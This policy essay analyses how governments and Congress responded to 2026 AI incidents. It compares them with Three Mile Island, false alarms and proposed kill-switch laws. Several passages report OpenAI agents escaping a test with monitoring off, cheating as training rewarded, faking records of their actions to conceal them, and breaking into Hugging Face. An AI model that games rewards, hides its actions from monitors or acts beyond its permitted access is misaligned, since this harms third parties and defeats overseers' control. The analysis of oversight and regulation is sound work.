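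The effect on responsibility fits Congress better. A senior Democrat on a committee anonymously told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker supported a special committee on AI because it would be "a waste" for staff to learn the subject when that committee could "do that work for me". The White House left safety largely to the AI companies, while several of their leaders were asking for government supervision.

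The experiment is weak evidence here because its subjects were a few dozen young men who had six minutes to decide, whereas members of Congress had months, expert advisers and a published report on what had happened.

### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, used the smoke experiment in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that smoke under a door is often better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but the alarm makes it common knowledge that there may be a fire, so people can leave without looking foolish. He thought nothing would do this for AI as capable as people. He expected experts to keep disagreeing about how near it was until very late, and each new achievement to seem unremarkable once it had happened. He noted that Enrico Fermi was confident in 1939 that a nuclear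 chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before Fermi produced the first one.

In her 2021 reply, *Beyond Fire Alarms*, the researcher Katja Grace doubted that fear of embarrassment explained as much as Yudkowsky supposed, since people in a smoky room may take their neighbours' calm as evidence that there is no danger. She added that people often respond to large dangers without any single signal. Concern can build through research, argument and smaller events, and a person can help by talking about the danger plainly, so on this view it is a mistake to wait for an alarm.

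The events of 2026 give some support to both Yudkowsky and Grace. Yudkowsky was writing about forecasts rather than accidents, but the break-in was about as close to an alarm as one could expect. The company responsible described it as a warning to the world, its rivals found similar cases, and an independent review confirmed the details. Less than two months later, the president could still call the danger a hoax and keep the support of his party's leaders. But many people did change their position between July and December, as Grace would expect. Neither argument includes an estimate of how fast such a change should happen, which matters because emergency action depends on speed.

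### Kingdon's policy window

Political scientists would look more at whether officials were in a position to act than at what they felt. John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with American officials and policy specialists working on health and transport in the late 1970s. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three streams that mostly flow separately. In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem. In the second, specialists develop and argue over solutions, often for years. In the third, politics changes through elections, public opinion and lobbying. A law becomes possible when someone joins all three during a policy window, a short period in which the problem is recognised, a solution is ready and the politics are favourable.

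A problem with AI became visible in July, but the proposed solutions were new and competed with one another. By 15 September, Stanciuc (2026) could list three Senate plans in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*: a kill switch, a safety regime and a ban on superintelligence. None had a timetable for a vote.

Politics was the biggest obstacle to emergency action. The break-in became public shortly before the summer recess, and the House then had only days of work before the campaign. The president opposed new rules, so a bill would have needed either his signature despite that opposition or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported the day after Congress returned that consensus was hard to reach while he remained opposed.

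Kingdon also found that a dramatic event seldom puts a subject on the agenda by itself. It has more effect if it confirms something people already suspected, or if similar events follow. This may be why alarm in Congress peaked in September. Members had read about the OpenAI attack in July and the Anthropic and Meta cases in August, so they were more willing to believe Coxon than they might have been in the spring.

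A policy window can close because people feel that they have dealt with the problem, even if they haven't. The September accord let politicians who did not want a law say that the problem had been addressed. Windows can also open on a schedule, and Kingdon thought that some of the most important ones open when the administration or control of Congress changes. The new Congress in January 2027 will bring the political stream closer to the other two, but the president will be the same.

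### What was different about Three Mile Island

The lack of casualties can't fully explain the lack of action, because the accident at Three Mile Island led to action without visibly hurting anyone. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The instruments suggested the valve had closed, and the operators misread what was happening and reduced the flow of emergency water. About half the reactor core melted. The roughly two million people in the area received an average radiation dose far smaller than that of a chest X-ray.

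Officials still treated the accident as an emergency. Two days in, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left. President Jimmy Carter visited the plant on 1 April and appointed a commission, which reported in October. Within weeks the nuclear regulator, the NRC, had the operators of similar reactors shut them down for changes. It issued no licences for new reactors for nearly a year. By December the industry had set up its own body to inspect plants.

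An earlier warning came in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at a plant in Ohio and the operators made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and survived, but the lesson did not reach the operators in Pennsylvania. Similarly, OpenAI missed its agents' internet use in May.

Comparisons of Chernobyl and the ozone treaty with slower cases suggest four conditions for a quick response. The table scores both accidents on them.

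| Condition | Three Mile Island | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| A clear cause | Yes, within months | Partly |
| Harm across borders | No | Very little |
| An institution ready to act | Yes, the NRC | Not in the United States; partly in the EU |
| A solution ready to adopt | Partly | Partly |

OpenAI established what its agents had done, but it gave several reasons why. Training had rewarded cheating, the agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and they adopted one another's goals. The company had also left its monitoring off, and the shared software had unknown flaws. These causes suggest different remedies, and someone who blames weak security will not see the point of a law about training.

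The break-in mostly involved American companies. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes that an American model attacked an American company, which then used a Chinese open model in its defence. Hugging Face had first tried American models, but their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked its requests to analyse the attack. Foreign governments had no injured citizens or contaminated land to complain about. OpenAI's intrusion into an Australian government health portal in June crossed a border, but it was much smaller.

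The biggest weakness was the lack of an American institution with the power to stop AI developers. In 1979 the NRC already licensed every commercial reactor in the country, so it could shut one down without asking Congress. CAISI had no such power. Officials could have tried export controls again, as they had in June, but those were poorly suited to stopping a test inside an American laboratory. The EU's AI Office did not gain its enforcement powers until 12 days after OpenAI's announcement.

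The proposed AI Kill Switch Act did not fit the July attack very well. It covers systems that a company offers to others, and Broadband Breakfast points out that it only counts incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. A kill switch would not have helped much anyway, because OpenAI was able to shut its agents down but did not know for more than a week that they had escaped. The company says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in, so a rule requiring such monitoring during tests would have been more relevant.

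Timing also matters, though the four conditions omit it. At Three Mile Island, people spent days not knowing whether the reactor would release far more radiation. The Hugging Face attack was over by the time the public learned of it. For officials who heard about it on 21 July, an inquiry was a more natural response than an emergency order.

### Did the warning work slowly?

Some people who follow Congress think the incidents affected its agenda, though they did not lead to the use of emergency powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier models that were under discussion by early December. All would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican,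 the strongest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use, and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others.

Those two provisions seem to respond to the July incident, in which an internal model attacked a third party. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members have also formed a caucus, which intends to investigate AI malfunctions quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits, told AP that she was more hopeful about a federal law than she had been a year earlier.

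Developers changed more than governments did. OpenAI says it now isolates its experiments more strictly and that it kept its largest planned training run on hold for a time.

It is hard to say how much of this the break-in caused, because Coxon's resignation, the Democrats' election victory and the November reports about unreleased models all came between July and the new bills. Kingdon would not expect to separate their effects, since in his theory events work in combination. A fair guess is that much of the bills' content came from the incidents, and that the later warnings and the elections won them their supporters.

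Any action the incidents eventually bring may come too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act would apply only 18 months after it became law. On METR's faster trend, the time horizon of the best models would grow 32-fold in that period. The bill has one Republican sponsor, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI committee because it would take work from their own. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that when Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, heard in November that Congress would take up the matter the next year, he called that "absolutely indefensible".

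### Agreeing on the triggers beforehand

Governments could avoid both the ambiguity and the delay by deciding in advance which events lead to which response. Officials would then only have to check whether one of those events had happened, and nobody would need to be the first to call it an emergency. The duty to report smallpox to the WHO already works this way.

The AI Kill Switch Act contains such a list. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes the Act's triggers, and the table compares some of them with what is publicly known about July.

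| Trigger in the bill | The July incident |
|---|---|
| The system conceals its actions from monitoring | Probably met, on a small scale |
| The system pursues a goal that its developer never intended | Arguable |
| The system sabotages an instruction to shut down | No public evidence |
| The system gains unauthorised access to its own weights | No public evidence |
| Unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Not met |

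The independent review found that agents had successfully faked records of their actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, which looks like concealment. It is harder to settle whether they had a goal of their own, because they were trying to pass a test OpenAI had set them, but by means it had not allowed. So even a written trigger leaves some room for argument. Under the bill's present wording, none of this would count, because the attack began in a structured test. Deleting the exception for structured tests would be an easy improvement, though developers would then need some protection for tests that deliberately provoke bad behaviour in a safely closed environment.

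The bill matches the response to the danger. Homeland Security could first tell a company to limit access, cut a system's computing power or disable one ability, and could order a full shutdown only if those steps were not enough. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, much longer than the July attack, which lasted about a weekend at Hugging Face.

OpenAI has since adopted a much faster rule for its own staff. When its monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, the people on duty are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule is useful because it requires people to stop the work when they are unsure, whereas unsure students in the smoke-filled room stayed seated.

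A government could copy the default for small steps, such as preserving records and letting an inspector see them, where a false alarm would do little harm. Copying it for shutdowns would be much riskier. Paul's worry about prescription software applies here, since hospitals and banks might depend on the system an automatic order shut down. Developers might also search less hard for incidents if finding one could halt their work, so the rules would need a heavier penalty for failing to look than for reporting.

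A list of triggers also works only if the officials who must act on it agree to. Even in the WHO's system, only the reporting is automatic. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Anadolu's summary, the Secretary of Homeland Security "could" issue an order, but a secretary serving a president who opposes regulation might decide not to.

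## Are governments right to stay calm?

Governments have a much stronger case for leaving frontier models mostly unrestricted than for saying so little about them. The most careful arguments for calm are against restricting AI, and they don't justify keeping the public uninformed. Some of the alternatives to restriction proposed alongside them would work badly if the public knew little about AI.

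### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the most developed case for staying calm. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, calls AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. Such technologies can transform the world, but nobody treats them as a separate species.

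That September, Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Many steps separate a new ability in a laboratory from an effect on society. A company has to turn the model into a product, customers have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws often have to change. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, so governments have many chances to intervene and can worry less about how fast models improve. They also think that people can control AI without first aligning it with human goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

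*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, relies on slow adoption mainly in its argument about jobs, though people often summarise its whole view that way. It points out that a criminal doesn't have to retrain a workforce before using a new model. Its argument about misuse relies on the balance between attack and defence. Automated tools that anyone can download have for years found software flaws on a scale that no person could match. They have mostly helped defenders, who have better access to the systems they are testing.

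Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to spend money on resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Governments could help hospitals and power companies test their own systems, reward people who report flaws, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They expect restrictions on models to gain only a few months, because open models are about that far behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted more time would have to license models and restrict open ones.

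They consider a restriction extraordinary to the extent that it comes before any demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order against Anthropic arguably did all three.

In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Ten months earlier, he and Kapoor had written that it would hold even if AI improved itself. METR's finding that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup in Anthropic's progress gives much more reason to take this exception seriously, though it doesn't show that a discontinuity has happened.

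### Do the warnings serve somebody's interests?

David Sacks and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defend staying calm by questioning the people who raise the alarm. Sanger and Volz report that Sacks dismissed Jacob Coxon's warnings as a coordinated media operation and that Huang blamed the cybersecurity industry for the latest fears.

It is reasonable, up to a point, to suspect that people who warn about AI are serving their own interests. A company that calls its model dangerously powerful is also advertising it, and strict rules can hurt small rivals more than large developers. Security firms sell more when their customers are frightened. But Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, and Sacks is a technology investor, so dismissing people for their financial interests would rule out critics of the warnings too. The suspicion also doesn't apply to many of the people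 who are worried. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter in 2026 calling on the industry to slow down and the government to step in.

A speaker's interests are more useful for deciding which claims to check first. A chief executive's prediction that AI will soon transform everything deserves skepticism. OpenAI's admission that its own agents broke into another business deserves much less, because the company faced subpoenas and a lawsuit as a result, and outside investigators confirmed the details.

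People can also dismiss calm about AI by pointing to the motives behind it. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, oliviahelens suspects that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't affect whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

### Is there a safety test to build rules on?

A column in Semafor argues that the secrecy around the White House's testing framework matters less than critics think, because officials don't yet have a good safety test to hide. Nobody knows exactly how large language models work or whether people can fully control them, and few experts expect anyone to certify a model as safe. The column compares AI to aviation in the 1920s, which became safe over decades as people learned from crashes.

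This is a good argument against an official "safe" label, which could give people false confidence, but a weaker one against other rules. In 1926, before the science of flight was mature, Congress told the Commerce Department to license pilots, inspect aircraft and investigate accidents, and the investigations helped to develop that science. A government can likewise require developers to secure their models and report accidents without knowing how to prove that a model is safe.

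Whether the lack of a test counts for or against a model also depends on who has the burden of proof. Missing evidence keeps a new medicine off the market. The columnist also concedes that anyone who takes loss of control seriously must regard AI as the first technology for which learning from disasters is too dangerous.

### What the incidents of 2026 change

The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against the claim that risks arise at deployment. OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible, and no criminal was misusing it. A government that watched only for harm from products on sale would not have been monitoring that model.

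Other details fit the normal-technology view fairly well. The agents escaped through ordinary software flaws while OpenAI's monitoring was off, and better computer security would probably have stopped them. Hugging Face contained the attack with help from an open model. Controlling AI may be technically easy, but one of the world's richest developers failed to do it for weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence therefore depends on companies taking the precautions they know how to take, which governments can't assume.

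The Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* argues that the incidents are easy to dismiss because they did little damage. It compares them to intelligence that American agencies received in the summer before the attacks of 11 September 2001. That comparison seems stronger in hindsight, since agencies also receive many alarming reports that come to nothing. A small accident is still useful evidence about whether safeguards work, even if it can't show how bad a large one would be.

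### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is the largest recent attempt to quantify the danger. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's scores and reasons, and can then revise their answers. It recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

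For each of 24 risks that they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this once assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual, and again assuming that companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions.

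| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5 percent | 12 percent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21 percent | 12 percent |
| AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend | About 17 percent | 9 percent |

With business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks were at 10 percent or more. With precautions, five stayed above 10 percent and none fell below 5 percent.

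These figures are probably too high, for several reasons given in the study. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each expert rated only the risks in their own field, which they may take especially seriously. The experts were not trained forecasters, who usually give extreme events lower odds. The format may also have raised the figures, because people who divide points among five boxes tend to put some in every box.

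The word "catastrophic" also covers very different events. An expert who expected a $100 billion wave of cybercrime could give the same answer as one who expected an engineered plague. American agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a million deaths would count as a loss of over $10 trillion, a hundred times the study's financial threshold of $100 billion.

The study is better evidence about who is worried than about how likely a disaster is. Concern clearly extends well beyond the staff of a few companies. Even if the experts overstated the first risk in the table fivefold, the chance of it causing a catastrophe would still be about 4 percent. But the study didn't cover what the precautions would cost, and anyone deciding whether to act needs to know that.

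### What false alarms have cost

The political scientist Ben Buchanan told Sanger and Volz that "there are only two ways to respond: too early or too late," and that the world had missed its chance to be too early. The American swine flu campaign of 1976 is the usual example of a government acting too early.

In late January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. Hansen and Tickner describe in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* how President Gerald Ford's advisers recommended vaccinating the whole country before the next winter. One member of an advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed this. Ford said he would rather be "ahead of the curve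 than behind it" and asked Congress for $135 million.

About 40 million of some 200 million Americans got the vaccine. Then doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease that can cause paralysis. It struck roughly one vaccinated person in 100,000 to 200,000, and fewer than one unvaccinated person in a million. By mid-December officials had counted 107 cases, including six deaths, and they suspended the programme. The epidemic never came. Federal and state agencies had spent more than $124 million on the campaign, and over 4,100 lawsuits probably cost the government about $100 million more.

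People still argue about whether the year 2000 computer bug was a false alarm. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so engineers feared that computers would read 2000 as 1900 and that banks and power grids would fail. The US Commerce Department estimated that American repairs cost about $100 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January. Sceptics point out that Italy and Russia had done much less and also had few problems. Defenders reply that such countries relied less on computers and used software that foreign companies had already fixed. The bug did cause some harm, including at a hospital in Sheffield, England. A computer there miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. The danger was real, but nobody can say how much of the spending was necessary.

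Acting on a remote danger can do far more harm than that. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that Pakistani scientists might help al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon. Vice President Dick Cheney concluded that a catastrophe on that scale called for action even when it was very unlikely, a view that became known as the "one percent doctrine". Sanger and Volz mention it because an Anthropic researcher's estimate of the risk of mass extinction is at least ten times that one percent. Critics see the same reasoning in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which American leaders justified by citing weapons stockpiles that did not exist. The war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

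### How common are false alarms?

Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 *Late Lessons* volume is the best-known attempt to find cases of needless government precautions. For the first volume, the editors had asked industry representatives for examples and received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner instead searched the literature and collected 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction to a health or environmental danger. They counted a case as a genuine overreaction only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later research gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk didn't exist.

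| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

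The other three genuine false alarms were American too: a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, long delays in approving irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms shouldn't stop governments from taking precautions where the evidence warrants them.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, attacked the journal article behind the chapter for labelling highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for instance by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. He argued that such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might be why so few false alarms turned up. The list of real risks offers some support for this, since it includes the flavouring MSG, which food regulators generally consider safe.

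If all 32 undecided cases eventually proved harmless, the count of false alarms could rise from 4 to as many as 36. The 88 cases are the ones critics chose to complain about, so they can't show what share of all warnings is wrong. The review covers only health and the environment, so it leaves out Iraq.

Another problem with applying the definition to AI is that it leaves out warnings that didn't lead to regulation. The false claim that the MMR vaccine caused autism reduced vaccination in Britain, but the review doesn't count it as a false alarm. The chapter is therefore fairly good evidence that regulators seldom act against imaginary dangers, but poor evidence about how much harm false public warnings do.

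### When is it worth acting?

A simple calculation helps show what people disagree about. Suppose a precaution costs C and would remove a share e of a loss L, which has probability p without the precaution. The expected benefit is p × e × L. The precaution is worthwhile if this exceeds C, that is, if p is greater than C ÷ (e × L).

If a precaution costs $50 billion and would prevent a fifth of a $10 trillion loss, the threshold is $50 billion ÷ (0.2 × $10 trillion), or 2.5 percent. The next table changes one number at a time.

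| Change | Threshold | Who might make it |
|---|---|---|
| The cost is $500 billion | 25 percent | Someone who expects a restriction to delay new medicines and other benefits |
| The cost is $5 billion | 0.25 percent | Someone who wants only testing and reporting |
| The precaution removes 2 percent of the loss | 25 percent | Someone who thinks that open models will soon catch up |
| It removes 40 percent | 1.25 percent | Someone who shares the Delphi experts' hopes for precautions |
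| The loss is $1 trillion | 25 percent | Someone who fears severe cyberattacks but not mass deaths |
| The loss is $100 trillion | 0.25 percent | Someone who fears losing nearly a year of the world's output |

Two people who both put the risk at 5 percent can therefore disagree about whether a precaution is worthwhile. If it costs $500 billion and prevents only 2 percent of the loss, the probability would have to reach 250 percent to justify it, which is impossible.

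The probability and the loss also have to describe the same event. Combining the Delphi study's 21.5 percent with a loss of $10 trillion would be a mistake, because the smallest catastrophe its experts considered was a loss of $100 billion. For a loss of that size, the precaution would cost $50 billion and save at most $20 billion, so it wouldn't be worth taking even if disaster were certain.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject much of this calculation. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, they describe a 2024 piece on estimates of existential risk as being about how "speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". They are right that nobody has measured these probabilities. But an official who does nothing still has to believe that the risk is below the threshold, or that the precaution wouldn't work, and the calculation at least shows how confident that official must be.

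It also makes Ford's decision look better than his reputation suggests. The 1968 influenza pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. Assuming vaccination would have prevented half of such a loss, spending $135 million made sense if a pandemic was more than about 7 percent likely. Including the cost of the lawsuits raises that threshold to about 12 percent. The one percent doctrine is much harder to defend. With the original example's numbers, a 1 percent risk justifies spending up to $20 billion, but an official who treated it as a certainty would spend up to $2 trillion.

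The rule gives the wrong answer when the precaution is itself dangerous. If a restriction carried a 1 percent chance of causing a separate $10 trillion disaster, perhaps by handing the lead to a more reckless country, its expected cost would rise by $100 billion and the threshold for acting would rise from 2.5 to 7.5 percent. A restriction could also make the original danger worse by keeping good models from the people defending computer systems. The share of the danger it removed would then be negative, and a higher probability of disaster would strengthen the case against acting. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in "The Paralyzing Principle" (*Regulation*, 2002) that a strong precautionary principle, which forbids any step that creates a risk, gives no guidance when inaction creates one too.

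The calculation also leaves out the option of acting in stages. In 1976 the government could have made the vaccine without injecting anyone, though the head of the disease control agency thought that distributing it later would take too long. Officials can similarly prepare for AI by hiring testers and writing emergency powers in advance. They can also reverse some mistakes quickly. Even if the June order was a false alarm, Anthropic's customers went without Fable 5 for less than three weeks.

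### Restricting AI and telling the public about it

Most of these objections apply to restrictions. Telling the public what officials know costs much less, so it can be worthwhile even if the danger is less likely or doing so reduces the harm by less. If a candid public statement caused $1 billion of disruption but reduced a $10 trillion loss by 1 percent, because more hospitals and banks repaired their systems in time, it would be worth making whenever the chance of that loss was above 1 percent.

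Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions but favour openness. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay of May 2026 lists transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers among the measures that both sides support, and says the federal government has taken no concrete action on them. It also calls for early warning systems and for officials to pass information quickly to those who need to defend themselves. A resilience policy arguably needs more openness than a restriction does, because thousands of hospitals must be told to expect an attack before they can prepare for it, while Commerce Department officials could block a model by writing to one company.

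They also don't share Trump's lack of concern. In Mounk's 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called existential threats one of several "valid things to worry about" and said he was glad people were researching them. He expects change to take decades, which is a reason to use that time to prepare.

Officials who lack a valid safety test could say so. A useful statement might describe what testers have found, which dangers they can't yet measure, and where experts disagree. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on public warnings, recommends including the uncertainty in every warning and explaining afterwards why a false alarm happened. People have long feared that repeated false alarms make the public ignore real ones, so officials would still need to choose their warnings carefully.

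The saccharin case suggests that such a warning can be a modest step. In 1977 the FDA wanted to ban the sweetener after studies linked it to bladder cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that saccharin caused cancer in rats through a process that doesn't apply to people, and Congress removed the label in 2000. The warning was wrong, but people could still buy saccharin the whole time.

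Openness would also help a government that had examined the danger and found it small. During the MMR scare, health agencies kept recommending the vaccine and could point to large studies that found no link with autism. American officials have published no comparable evidence that frontier models are safe, so people have little basis for sharing their calm.
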